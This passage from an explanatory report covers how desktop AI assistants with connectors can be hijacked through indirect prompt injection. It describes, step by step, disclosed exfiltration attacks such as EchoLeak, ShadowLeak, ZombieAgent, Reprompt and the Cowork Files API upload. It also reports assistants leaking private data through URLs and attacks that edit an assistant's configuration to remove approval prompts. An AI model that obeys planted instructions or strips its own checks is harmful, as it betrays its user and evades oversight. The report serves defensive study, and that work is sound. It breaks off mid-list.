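# Desktop AI assistants with connectors as a target for credential theft, account takeover and data theft

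## What is a desktop AI assistant with connectors, and what can it reach?

A desktop AI assistant is an application on a personal computer that answers questions and can also use files, programs and connected apps. Two examples are Anthropic's Claude Desktop and OpenAI's ChatGPT desktop app. Anthropic also makes Claude Code, and OpenAI makes Codex, which are coding assistants that work inside a programmer's project. A connector lets the assistant read from or act in another service, such as a mailbox, a payment system or a code host (a site where programmers keep and review source code).

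A chatbot that can read only what the user types can do little harm beyond giving a wrong answer. When the same model is connected to a mailbox and a code host, it can forward a contract or change a program under the user's name. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely*, a guide to the company's assistant for office work, says the harm from a failure depends almost entirely on what Claude can read and what it is allowed to do.

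A developer at a small firm that sells booking software might start with an assistant that can only search the web and work in one folder on her laptop.

### From a request to an action

She asks the assistant to look up the current price of the firm's hosting plan and enter it in a cost sheet in that folder. The language model cannot open a web page or a file. It takes in text and produces text, and the application around it does the rest:

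1. The application sends the model her request, the earlier conversation and a list of tools, each with a plain-language description and the format it expects.
2. The model answers with a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and supplies its inputs. Here the tool is a web search and the input is the search terms.
3. The application compares the call with its permission settings. It then runs the call, refuses it, or shows an approval prompt, which asks the user to confirm the action first.
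4. The application adds the result of the tool call to the conversation.
5. The model works through the longer conversation and produces either another tool call or a final answer.

For the hosting price, the cycle runs about four times, as the assistant searches, opens a page, opens the sheet and writes the figure. The conversation then contains both the developer's instruction and the text of a web page written by a stranger, and the model receives both in the same form. Indirect prompt injection relies on this mixture. In this attack, an outsider places instructions in content that the assistant reads while working for its user.

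The cycle does not have to run on the desktop. According to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork*, Cowork runs tasks in an isolated environment on Anthropic's servers and continues when the user closes the laptop, though some older tasks still run locally. A cloud session can reach the computer only through the Claude Desktop app, while the app is open, and can reach only folders that the user has connected. Cloud sessions keep the code that Claude writes off the user's machine, but any local file they open goes to Anthropic's servers for processing.

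### Connectors, MCP servers and extensions

Many connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024 for connecting AI applications to tools and data. Before MCP, developers often had to write separate code to connect each application to each service. OpenAI adopted the standard in March 2025.

Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) describes a host, clients and servers. The host is the assistant application. For each service, it creates a client, a component that communicates with exactly one server. The MCP server is the program that offers the tools, and it runs either on the user's computer or remotely. The client requests a list of tools from its server, and the host includes them in the list it gives the model in step 1.

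The host is responsible for most of the security. It controls which connections exist, enforces consent and keeps the full conversation. Each server should receive only the information it needs and should not be able to see into the other servers. But the host also combines results from all its clients into one context for the model, so the model can receive text from a mail server alongside text from a payment server, even though the two servers never exchange messages.

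A hosted connector runs over the network. When the developer connects her mail, the assistant's provider calls the mail service from its own cloud, not from her laptop. Anthropic also uses its cloud to reach custom connectors, which users add by entering a server's address. A connector inherits the user's permissions in the service, so Claude cannot open a file there that she cannot open herself. OpenAI says apps in ChatGPT inherit the user's permissions too. However, a custom connector that uses a shared credential can reach whatever that credential can, which may be more than any single employee could see.

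A local MCP server is an ordinary program on the user's machine, often installed as an extension (add-on software for the assistant, code editor or browser). A desktop extension for Claude is a zip archive containing the server and a file that describes it. Anthropic designed these extensions to install in a few clicks and update automatically. The server has the same permissions as any other program the user runs, so the operating system would not stop an extension that offers only calendar tools from opening the user's other files.

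Anthropic says one benefit of extensions is that they use the user's existing sign-ins and browser sessions without further setup. A malicious extension would have the same access. Organisations can limit employees to a list of approved extensions, but the list is off by default, and until an owner turns it on, employees can install any extension in the registry.

### Control of the browser and the screen

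If a service has no connector, the assistant can operate its website by opening pages, clicking, typing and filling in forms. In the Chrome side panel, Claude can see the page the user is on, even if it is behind a login, so it needs no separate permission from the service.

Screen control, which Anthropic calls computer use, extends the assistant's reach. The desktop app takes screenshots for the model, and the model's tool calls are clicks and keystrokes. Claude asks the user for permission before using each app, but Anthropic acknowledges that no sandbox separates Claude from the screen and that a link in a permitted app can open another app the user never approved.

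Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* prohibits some browser actions in every mode, including purchases, account creation, permanent deletions and following instructions found in emails or web content. Other actions, such as granting authorisations, always need the user's explicit permission. The ban on following instructions found in emails or web content is more an intention than a guarantee, because the model has to recognise such an instruction before it can decline it.

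### Credentials and where they sit

Each of these links depends on a credential, which is anything that proves identity or permission to a system, such as a password. A connector usually does not need the user's password. When the developer clicks "Connect", the mail service shows its own sign-in page. After she approves the request, the service issues an access token, a credential that lets software act for her without her password. The token's scope is the set of actions and data it permits, such as reading mail but not sending it.

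Access tokens tend to expire quickly, so many services also issue a refresh token, which the software exchanges for new access tokens without making the user sign in again. A stolen access token may give a thief only an hour of access. If the thief also copies the refresh token and anything else the service requires for the exchange, that access may last until someone revokes the refresh token.

An API key, a long string that identifies a program or account to a service, is simpler and often more dangerous. A programmer copies it from a settings page, and it commonly works until somebody cancels it. A session cookie is the credential a website leaves in the browser after sign-in. Anyone with a valid copy can often continue the session without the password or the second sign-in step.

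Cookies are kept in the browser's storage on the computer, and saved passwords are usually there or in a password manager. Keys for local MCP servers are also on the computer, but how well they are protected varies. The security firm Trail of Bits reported in *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) that on macOS, every user and process on the machine could read Claude Desktop's configuration file, including any API keys written in it as plain text. For extensions, Anthropic encrypts values using the secure storage built into macOS or Windows, but only if the extension's author marks them as sensitive.

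How well Claude Code protects its sign-in tokens for MCP servers depends on the operating system. SecretSpec, a project that makes a tool for managing secrets, reports in *Claude Code Stores OAuth Tokens in Plaintext* that the tokens go into the encrypted keychain on macOS when it is available. On Linux and Windows, they go into a file in the user's home directory. File permissions keep other accounts out of the Linux file, but not a malicious program running as the same user.

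The assistant's provider holds the tokens for hosted connectors. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, connector tokens never enter the environment where Claude's code runs, because Anthropic's servers make the connector calls. Code in that environment therefore cannot copy a mail connector's token, but an attacker who steers the assistant may not need the token, because the assistant can still use the connector.

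The connector's operator can be a third holder of credentials. If an outside company runs the MCP server that links an assistant to an accounting system, the assistant's provider holds a credential for that company's server, and the company holds another for the accounting system. The developer then also relies on the security of a company she may know only from a directory listing.

### What the products allow by default

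An approval prompt lets the user decide whether an action starts. A sandbox is an environment that limits which files, programs and networks the assistant can reach, regardless of what the user approves or the model outputs.

By late 2026 Anthropic had moved most users away from approving routine steps. In the newest version of Claude, "Auto" is the default on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. In this mode, Claude reviews its own actions for safety, blocks those it judges unsafe and continues with the rest, though it still asks before permanently deleting files. Enterprise plans default to "Manual", in which Claude asks the user for approval, but new tasks in the Chrome side panel start in Auto on those plans too.

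Users can also set each connector tool to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". Anthropic's help articles differ on what "Always allow" means in Auto mode. According to the introduction to Cowork, Claude still judges calls that write or delete. According to one version of the safety guide, tools set to "Always allow" are exempt from screening unless the connector marks them as destructive. It is safer to assume the weaker protection when configuring the product.

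Anthropic has made a similar change to Claude Code. Recent versions start terminal and code-editor sessions in an automatic mode, where a second model, the classifier, reviews actions in place of the user. The sandbox for shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) is a separate feature that the user must switch on. By default, according to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, sandboxed commands can write only inside the working folder and need approval for each new internet domain, but they can read nearly the whole computer, including the usual files for cloud credentials and SSH keys (used to log in to remote servers). Anthropic also notes that the sandbox does not restrict MCP servers or Claude Code's built-in tools.

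OpenAI sets different defaults for connected apps and for the local machine. For connected apps, the default is "Allow low-risk actions", according to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*. Under this setting, ChatGPT takes low-risk actions without confirmation, but it may require confirmation for higher-risk actions or refuse them. OpenAI's examples of actions that can require more review include sending an email, editing a file, changing sharing settings and making a purchase. Tightening the setting does not revoke access the user has already granted. To revoke it, the user has to disconnect the account.

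Eligible ChatGPT users can also create tasks that start when something happens in a connected service. OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* lists a new Gmail message and activity on a proposed code change in GitHub, a code-hosting service, among the triggers. A stranger's email can therefore start a task while the user is away, although the task pauses if an action needs approval.

OpenAI is stricter on the local machine. According to its *权限* ("Permissions"), the ChatGPT desktop app and Codex can by default edit files in the current workspace and run routine commands, but they ask before using the internet or leaving the workspace. Automatic review and full access are available only after the user enables them. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* adds that the operating system enforces the sandbox.

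The security firm PromptArmor reports that the Codex desktop app can read any file on the computer, even in its most restrictive mode. This is consistent with the workspace boundary if the boundary restricts writing but not reading, as OpenAI's name for the sandbox setting, "workspace-write", suggests.

Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot can also work with mail and files. Their defaults need a separate check, because Anthropic and OpenAI chose different defaults for similar products.

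### The developer's assistant, one connection at a time

Over several months, the developer adds her mail, the firm's shared drive, its code host, the console that controls its rented cloud servers, and its payment service. She connects the first three through hosted connectors. She installs a local MCP server for the cloud console and has it use a key already on her laptop. She connects the payment service through a custom connector with a fixed API key. She accepts the broadest permissions each time so she won't have to return to the settings.

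| Connection | Can read | Can change | Can send | Credential and its place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web access | Public pages | Nothing directly | Search terms and page requests | None |
| Local folder | Source code, notes, any keys left in the folder | Files in the folder | Nothing by itself | Her own rights on the laptop |
| Mail | Messages and attachments, including password-reset links | Drafts, labels, deletions | Email in her name | Tokens, with the assistant's provider |
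| Shared drive | Contracts, staff and customer files open to her | Documents and sharing settings | Invitations and links to outsiders | Tokens, with the assistant's provider |
| Code host | Private code, bug reports | Code, proposed changes | Comments and files, some of them public | Tokens, with the assistant's provider |
| Cloud console | Server settings, logs, databases | Servers, user accounts, new keys | Copies of data to other accounts | Key in a file on the laptop |
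| Payment service | Customers, invoices, balances | Prices, subscriptions | Refunds and payment links | API key, with the assistant's provider |

This is the most access her grants allow, and she could narrow most of them. A token's scope might cover only reading mail. On Team and Enterprise plans, an owner can let Claude search and summarise email but block it from sending any, and individual users cannot override the block.

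Anthropic gives two conditions for a successful prompt injection: the assistant can read content from outside the user's trusted sources, and it can take actions that could harm the user. In the first month, web access met the first condition, but the second was only weakly met because the assistant could do little beyond editing one folder and requesting pages. The mail connector meets both conditions by itself, because anyone who knows the developer's address can email text to the model, and the connector can send her messages to other people.

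## Why can an email or a web page give the assistant orders?

Suppose a stranger emails the developer and includes a paragraph addressed to her assistant, asking it to find a contract and send it to another address. When she later asks the assistant to summarise her unread mail, the email becomes part of the conversation, as the web page with the hosting price did. The conversation now contains both her request and the stranger's, and nothing in the design of a language model guarantees that it will act only on hers.

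### One sequence of text

A language model reads its input as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The developer's request, the tool descriptions and the stranger's email are all in that sequence. The application puts role labels such as "user" or "tool" around each part, and AI companies train their models to treat a user's text as a request and a tool's result as information. But the labels are also tokens, and the model responds to them only because of its training, so other cues in the text can outweigh them. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes labels and written warnings as useful engineering that does not create a hard security boundary.

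Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how much models rely on the labels. They built role probes, small classifiers that estimate from a model's internal activity which role it has assigned to each token. They trained the probes on identical passages of web text inside different labels, so the probes could learn the effect of a label but not how users or tools usually sound. They then relabelled the users' words in 200 real conversations as tool output. Across four models, the probes still gave this text a 76–88% probability of being the user's and no more than 20% of being a tool's. If the labels had determined the role, the probes should have identified almost all of the text as tool output.

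This confusion also predicted whether attacks worked. Ye and colleagues tried 1,000 times to make an AI agent send out a private file, keeping the planted command the same and changing the text around it. The attack succeeded in 2% of the attempts where the command registered least strongly as user text, and in 70% of those where it registered most strongly. The models they probed had 20 to 120 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so the measurements do not establish that the same mechanism operates in larger models.

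### From typed prompts to planted ones

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. Simon Willison, the software developer who popularised it, says in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that he named it after SQL injection, an older attack on databases, because both attacks mix trusted and untrusted content. He distinguishes prompt injection, which can harm the user, from jailbreaking, in which users try to make a chatbot produce something that its maker forbids and may be embarrassed by.

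*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that the assistant will read. Earlier research had assumed that the attacker was the person typing. The researchers tested Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, through a browser sidebar that let it read the open page. Instructions that a human visitor could not see changed the chatbot's behaviour. In one demonstration, it made small talk until the user gave a name, then offered a link meant to carry the name to the attacker. The researchers played the user themselves and kept the planted text on their own machines.

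Bing Chat ended the session when a user typed a jailbreak but followed similar instructions when they came from a web page, because Microsoft had protected only the chat box.

For riskier tests, Greshake and colleagues built a mock assistant that could read and send email, look up contacts and save notes. Its tools returned prepared content and reached no real systems. An email with planted instructions made the assistant forward those instructions to the user's contacts, as a computer worm would. In another test, the assistant saved planted instructions in its notes and followed them again in a later session when the user asked it to read the notes.

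The attack was weaker against GitHub Copilot, a code-completion tool. Instructions in a software package could influence its suggestions in small examples, but had much less effect in larger applications. Greshake and colleagues reported a lack of effective protections. The tools they gave their mock assistant were a guess about future products, and the developer's mail connector now offers the most important ones.

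### An attack that needs no password

The stranger who emailed the developer does not have her password, access token or session cookie. If the model follows the planted request, the assistant makes an ordinary tool call with her token. The mail service receives a valid request within the token's scope and cannot distinguish it from one she intended. Ross McKerchar of the security firm Sophos says the agent follows the injected instructions with the user's privileges. A stronger password or a second sign-in step would not help, because the developer has already signed in.

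*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an older version of this failure at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare's users shared a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. A user could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write in its own system folder, where it kept usage statistics and Tymshare stored its billing records.

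One user, who had no authority over the billing file, named it as the destination for the compiler's debugging output. The operating system checked the compiler's permission to write there rather than the user's, and let the compiler overwrite the billing records.

Hardy traced the loss to a program that "serves two masters". The compiler had one authority from the user and another from its special permission, and it could not specify which to use for each file. His solution was a capability, a reference that identifies a file and carries permission to use it. A user without permission to write to the billing file would have no capability for it to give the compiler.

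Like the compiler, the desktop assistant holds authority, here over the developer's mail, code and payments, and processes input from people who lack it. However, the Tymshare user could choose only a file name, and the compiler then did what its programmers had written, whereas a stranger can email instructions for an entire task, which the model may carry out over several steps. Capabilities help only if something tracks whose request each action serves. A model that confuses the developer's words with a stranger's cannot do that reliably, so the software around it would have to.

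### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

In December 2025, David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the two attacks' similar names mislead developers about how fully they can fix prompt injection.

SQL is a language for working with databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker enters database commands in a form on a website, and the site pastes them into a command of its own. Parameterised queries solve this by sending the command and the user's values to the database separately, so the database never treats what the user types as an instruction.

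David C argues that a language model has no equivalent place to make that separation, because it handles everything as text from which to predict the next token. Developers can train a model to prioritise instructions, mark outside content as data or scan it for attacks. These measures add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. He therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and thinks prompt injection may never be fully removed. He advises developers to limit what the system can do with ordinary software rules, and to reconsider using a language model where the remaining risk is too great.

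He also fears a repeat of SQL injection. Those attacks peaked around 2010, after many websites had come to depend on databases without protecting them, and a decade of breaches led to safer defaults. His conclusion is about current models, and researchers are still looking for designs that would let a model use information from untrusted text without following instructions in it.

The laboratories largely accept the diagnosis. The Frontier Model Forum, their industry body, defines prompt injection as an attack that arises when a system does not clearly separate trusted instructions from untrusted data. In December 2025, OpenAI wrote that the problem "is unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to scams on the web (reported in Fortune, 2025). The laboratories disagree with the pessimists about how rare successful attacks can become.

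OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real-world prompt injection attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people into giving away access. According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Hardens ChatGPT Atlas Against Prompt Injection Attacks*, OpenAI trains language models to act as attackers and search for injections that unfold over many steps. When they find a new kind of attack, OpenAI trains its agent to resist it and uses the record of the attack to improve its monitoring and other safeguards. The Decoder reports that OpenAI is optimistic this cycle can substantially reduce the risk over time, but concedes that firm guarantees are difficult.

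Anthropic has acted on a similar judgement. It made auto mode the default in Claude Code, which Willison reads as a sign that the company is very confident in the mode.

Training appears to help against familiar attacks. In one test by Ye and colleagues, most models almost never followed an ordinary planted command, but a new style of attack succeeded more than half the time against every model. The researchers infer that the models recognise known attack patterns but do not reliably identify where text came from. If they are right, each new pattern needs its own round of training. A model that learns to reject every request to upload a file may also refuse such requests from the developer.

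Willison is just as wary of products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, which he calls a failing grade in web security. One attack in 20 would still get through, and an attacker can send 20 emails for almost nothing. OpenAI's approach could greatly reduce the number of victims, but an assistant could still be too unsafe to trust with a company's payments. The Decoder calls OpenAI's comparison with web scams misleading, but in making it OpenAI does at least concede that some attacks will succeed. The damage then depends on what the assistant can reach.

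### The lethal trifecta

Willison gives the name "lethal trifecta" to three capabilities that together expose a user to data theft:

- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could control;
- a way to communicate externally that could carry the data out.

The last of these makes exfiltration possible, which means moving data to a place an attacker can read. A request for a web page or an image can carry data in its address, as can a link that the user clicks, so the assistant does not need a tool for sending messages. A single connector can supply all three capabilities. Willison cites an MCP server for GitHub that could read public bug reports, access private code and publish proposed changes.

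Vendors have usually fixed such flaws by blocking the route data could take out of the affected product. That protects the product as shipped, but a user who adds a mail connector from one company and a file server from another may recreate the same combination. According to The Next Web's *Four teams just broke AI agents four ways in ten days* (2026), connectors give agents all three capabilities by default.

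### Counting the paths

An attack needs a connected source that can bring in untrusted text, one that holds private data, and one through which data can go out. If the developer has connected U sources of the first kind, P of the second and O of the third, she has created U × P × O possible paths. PromptArmor divides connector risk similarly, into untrusted intake, sensitive intake and downstream actions.

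In the first month she has web access and one folder that contains only files she trusts. The web brings in untrusted text, the folder holds private data, and the web is also the way out. That gives 1 × 1 × 1 = 1 path. The count then rises with each connection:

| Connection added | U | P | O | Possible paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web access and trusted folder | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mail | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
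| Shared drive | 3 | 3 | 3 | 27 |
| Code host | 4 | 4 | 4 | 64 |
| Cloud console | 4 | 5 | 4 | 80 |
| Payment service | 4 | 6 | 4 | 96 |

When everything is connected, untrusted text can arrive through the web, mail, the shared drive and the code host, so U is 4. Every source except the web holds private data, so P is 6. Data can leave through the same four sources that bring in untrusted text, so O is also 4. One of the 96 paths starts with a planted bug report on the code host, continues to the customer list in the payment service and ends with an email to the attacker.

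The result is the number of combinations to check, not a probability, so she is not 96 times as likely to lose data as she was in the first month. Some paths may be impractical, and a single permission setting can block many at once. If she stops the assistant from sending email, O falls to 3 and the count falls to 72. If she disconnects the web instead, U and O both fall to 3 and the count falls to 54. All the paths disappear only when one of the three numbers reaches zero.

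The count also depends on how she classifies each connection. The table treats the cloud console and the payment service only as places that hold private data. But the console can copy data to another account, and counting it as a way out would raise O to 5 and the total to 120. A customer could also write something misleading in a payment note, which would make the payment service a source of untrusted text.

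Sources of untrusted text are easy to overlook because a tool that only fetches information may look harmless. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (*No-Box Vulnerability Analysis*, 2026) studied 177 tools on 20 widely used MCP servers and confirmed that 95 were vulnerable to indirect prompt injection. They counted a tool as vulnerable if attacker-controlled text could reach the model through it under certain conditions, whether or not a particular model would follow it. Of the tools they examined, 132 passed outside data to the model without cleaning it.

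Even a careful count goes out of date, because connectors change. PromptArmor, which sells security for AI applications, tracked 2,517 connectors for Claude and ChatGPT from mid-May to the end of June 2026. In that time, 931 of them had changes to their capabilities, permissions or other details, usually with no notice to the user and no new request for consent. A connector that could only read files when the developer approved it may later be able to share them.

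### Harm without data leaving

The trifecta describes data theft, but an attacker may want something else. A planted instruction could make the assistant issue a refund, delete a database or give a stranger an account on the firm's cloud servers, none of which requires sending out private data.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) tries to cover such cases by recommending that an agent working without supervision have no more than two of three properties in a session: it can process untrustworthy input, it can reach sensitive systems or private data, and it can change state (alter something such as a file, a balance or a setting) or communicate externally. An assistant that needs all three should have a person approve its actions or use another reliable check.

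Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the addition of state changes but later found a gap in the rule. The rule allows an agent to combine untrustworthy input with the ability to change state, as long as it has no access to sensitive systems or private data, and he pointed out that this combination can cause harm by itself.

The developer's assistant has four sources of untrusted text and can make changes in six places: the folder, mail, the shared drive, the code host, the cloud console and the payment service. That makes 24 pairs of source and place. Blocking every outgoing channel would eliminate the 96 data-theft paths but leave all 24 pairs in place.

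Whether a planted instruction leads to such a change depends partly on who confirms the action. *The Summer of Johann*, by Willison, describes what the security researcher Johann Rehberger calls the AI Kill Chain, in which a prompt injection turns the assistant into a confused deputy and the application then runs the assistant's tool calls automatically. A person who reads each approval prompt can break the sequence at the last step. In Claude's Auto mode, the developer must approve the permanent deletion of a file, but for many other actions she relies on Claude's own judgement.

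Attackers can also target the assistant's own settings. In several demonstrations that Willison summarises, researchers used a coding assistant's permission to write files to change its configuration so that it could run more dangerous tools without asking. This change sends nothing out and looks like an ordinary file edit, but it removes the approval prompts that might have stopped the next action.

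## How does private data leave through connected apps?

The developer's assistant can send data out through the web, mail, the shared drive and the code host. She connected all four and can disconnect any of them. Between June 2025 and September 2026, firms that sell security products demonstrated data theft from assistants made by Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. None of the cases they published was a real attack. Some of the data left through routes that no user had set up, because they belonged to the company running the assistant.

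### The kinds of exit

The most familiar way for private data to leave is in a web address. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that a browser requesting a page sends the site the full address, and that sites commonly log these addresses. If an assistant opens an address on an attacker's site that includes a customer's name, the name ends up in the attacker's log even if the page doesn't exist.

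Images work the same way, because the application has to request the picture from its address. Willison calls this Markdown exfiltration, after the formatting language chatbots use for links and images. Unlike images, links normally need a click. But PromptArmor points out that chat apps such as Telegram and Slack may fetch a preview of a link in an assistant's reply, which sends the same request without a click.

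All of this looks like ordinary browsing, and an office requests thousands of pages and pictures a day. United Nations University describes a demonstration against Copilot in which researchers disguised the text of emails as routine browser traffic, and it looked like normal activity to network monitors.

Some products let the assistant's code contact only an approved list of domains. The list restricts which sites the code can reach, but not which accounts it can use on them. If an approved site accepts uploads, an attacker can open an account there and have the assistant upload a file to it. The upload appears in the network log as an approved program contacting an approved site.

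Private data can also leave through the AI provider's own storage. Providers let customers upload files for a model to work on, and an assistant contacts its provider all day. A company that blocked the provider's domain would block the assistant too.

An attacker who uses a connector with write access to send data out doesn't need to disguise the transfer, because an email or folder invitation sent with the developer's token looks like one she meant to send. The GitHub server in Willison's example had write access. The demonstrations below did not need it, so read-only connectors alone would not have stopped them.

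Data can also leave through a service inside the provider's systems. Two users' sessions may run in separate environments but use the same internal service, for example to download software. If both sessions can read from and write to that service, one can leave data there for the other. From outside, this looks like the victim's session using the provider's own infrastructure.

*ChatGPT*, a post on Johann Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, describes an early isolation failure within a single user's account. Custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that people configure and share, all ran their code in the same environment, so one GPT could read or overwrite files the user had given to another. OpenAI fixed this in May 2024.

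### EchoLeak

In January 2025, Aim Labs, the research team of the security firm Aim Security, reported a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. Microsoft finished fixing it in May, and Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The researchers called the flaw EchoLeak and described it as the first zero-click vulnerability in an AI product, meaning one that works without the victim clicking or opening anything the attacker sends.

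The EchoLeak attack on Copilot began with an email. Copilot answers a question by first retrieving related material from the user's work data, which can include a stranger's email. The instructions in the email made Copilot put private data from its context into a web address. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, recognised EchoLeak as an extended version of an attack he had already seen in a dozen products. In the basic version, the user has to click a link to the address. EchoLeak needed no click because the user's own screen loaded content, such as an image, from the address.

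Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* describes how the attack got past several of Microsoft's defences in turn, including a classifier that looks for injected instructions and a filter that removes links. Each defence covered a different step, but a single email could get past them all.

The paper's subtitle calls EchoLeak a "real-world" exploit, meaning that it worked against a product in general use. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* gives its severity as 9.3 out of 10 and reports no evidence of malicious use. Microsoft says that no attacker obtained sensitive user data, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*.

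### ShadowLeak, a new rule and ZombieAgent

*ShadowLeak*, by the security firm Radware, describes an attack in which data leaves from the provider's servers rather than through the user's screen. It targets Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode that spends 5 to 30 minutes reading sources before writing a report. A user can let Deep Research read her Gmail and browse the web in the same task. In the demonstration, the user asked for research on the day's emails about a new employee. The agent read a genuine message from the personnel department and an email from the attacker. It then put the employee's name and home address into a URL on the attacker's server and opened it.

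The researchers needed several attempts to get the agent to send the data. It refused a plain request and another that claimed the user had asked for it. When they gave it a suspicious address, it searched the web for the address instead of opening it. Later versions sometimes got the agent to contact the server, but without the data. The researchers finally had the model change the form of the personal details before making the request, so the software that carried out the request did not recognise them. Radware reports that this version succeeded every time in repeated tests, but does not say how many tests it ran.

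A company could inspect EchoLeak's request on the user's device, but ShadowLeak's came from OpenAI's cloud, where the company's web gateway and laptop monitoring software could not inspect it. ShadowLeak's destination was also less restricted, because ChatGPT would display images only from a limited set of trusted domains, while Radware found no comparable limit on the pages the agent could open.

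Radware demonstrated the attack only through Gmail, but it argues that the attack could work through any connector that feeds text to the agent, including those for shared files, calendar invitations and bug reports.

Radware reported the flaw to OpenAI on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling Radware, and acknowledged it on 3 September. The flaw became public on 18 September, when *ShadowLeak* (Paganini, 2025) appeared.

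OpenAI's new rule let ChatGPT open web addresses only exactly as it received them. ChatGPT could no longer add a name to the end of an address, even if someone told it to. This blocked ShadowLeak because the attacker could not write the full address without already knowing the name they were trying to steal.

An assistant that cannot change a web address can still leak data by choosing which addresses to open. Opening one of N fixed addresses conveys log₂ N bits to whoever keeps the log of visits. With 32 addresses, each visit conveys five bits, enough to identify any letter of the alphabet. Radware's *ZombieAgent* attack used this method. The attacker's email supplied a set of complete addresses, each standing for a character, and ChatGPT opened them in the order that spelled out the private data, without breaking OpenAI's rule against changing addresses.

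Radware reported ZombieAgent on 26 September, eight days after ShadowLeak became public, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* names Gmail, Outlook, Google Drive and GitHub among the services whose data was exposed. The attack could also reach saved memories and chat history. The attacker's instructions could arrive in an email or in a file that the user shared with ChatGPT. Radware also showed that instructions placed in ChatGPT's memory could make it keep leaking data in later chats.

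The attack could also spread to other people. ChatGPT leaked email addresses from the victim's inbox, and the attacker's server sent the same malicious message to each address, so ChatGPT did not need permission to send email.

Since the December fix, ChatGPT can open a link from an email only if the link is in a well-known public index or the user supplied it directly, according to Briefly's *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*, a summary of an Ars Technica report. An address that an attacker has just created for one victim will usually fail that test. Gend's *AI agent link safety* says that when a link fails, ChatGPT can warn the user that it is unverified and may contain information from the conversation, but the user can still open it.

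OpenAI's broader mechanism, Safe Url, is designed to detect when information the assistant obtained during the conversation is about to go to a third party. ChatGPT then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request and prompts the agent to try another way. Safe Url covers searches and page visits in Deep Research, and page visits and bookmarks in Atlas, OpenAI's browser.

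Rehberger thinks some data could still leak. In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, he suggests that OpenAI also stop the agent from visiting the same address repeatedly in one session, which would make it harder to spell out data using a fixed set of addresses. He had not recently tested whether OpenAI already does this. He also worries that a developer at OpenAI who does not know about the check could release a feature without it.

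### Genuine links and the provider's own storage

Attackers can reach some assistants through web links as well as through emails and shared files. These assistants let a link fill in the user's message, which makes it easy to share a useful question but also lets an attacker write a message for someone else. The application then receives the attacker's text as if the user had typed it, so a defence that marks outside content as untrusted may not mark it.

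*Reprompt* (2026), by the data security firm Varonis, describes an attack on Copilot Personal, Microsoft's consumer assistant. The victim only had to click a link to a genuine Microsoft address. The attack needed no plugins or connectors. Copilot sent data to the attacker's server, and the exchange could continue after the user closed the session. *Researchers Uncover 'Reprompt' Attack* (2026) lists the user's location and summaries of their files among the data at risk.

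Varonis reported the Reprompt flaw in Copilot to Microsoft on 31 August 2025, and Microsoft released a fix on 13 January 2026, according to the security site BeyondMachines. Underhill (2026) also reports that Microsoft said it had patched the flaw, in *Microsoft Copilot Reprompt Attack Enables Stealthy Data Exfiltration*.

That same week, two days after Anthropic released Cowork as a research preview, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* described an attack that took files from Cowork without using an attacker's website. The user gave Cowork access to a folder that contained a document with hidden instructions. Cowork then uploaded another file from the folder to the attacker's Anthropic account. It did not ask for further approval, according to Briefly's *Anthropic's Files API exfiltration risk resurfaces in Cowork*, a summary of a report in The Register.

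Cowork restricted outgoing traffic to a list of approved domains. *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) explains that the list included Anthropic's own domain and that the upload used the attacker's API key instead of the victim's. Anthropic's storage service therefore treated the file as the attacker's. The filter worked as configured, but it did not check whose account the request used.

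PromptArmor says the weakness was already known and unresolved in Claude's coding environment when Cowork inherited it. On 16 January, *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* (Apostol, 2026) reported that Anthropic had acknowledged the risk and was updating the environment to restrict file access. *Claude Cowork Steals Your Files* (Rentier Digital, 2026), a personal blog, says Anthropic partly patched the flaw in mid-February. The blog is weak evidence of a fix, and it also describes the underlying problem as unsolved.

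Two months later, the security firm Oasis Security combined a prefilled link like Reprompt's with the exit from the Cowork case. Luz (2026), in *Claudy Day*, describes three flaws in Claude's web version:

- A link could open Claude with instructions that the user could not see.
- An open redirect on claude.com, a page that forwards visitors to any address named in the link, could make a malicious link look like one of Anthropic's.
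- Claude could send data out through Anthropic's Files API, the same storage service that received the files from Cowork.

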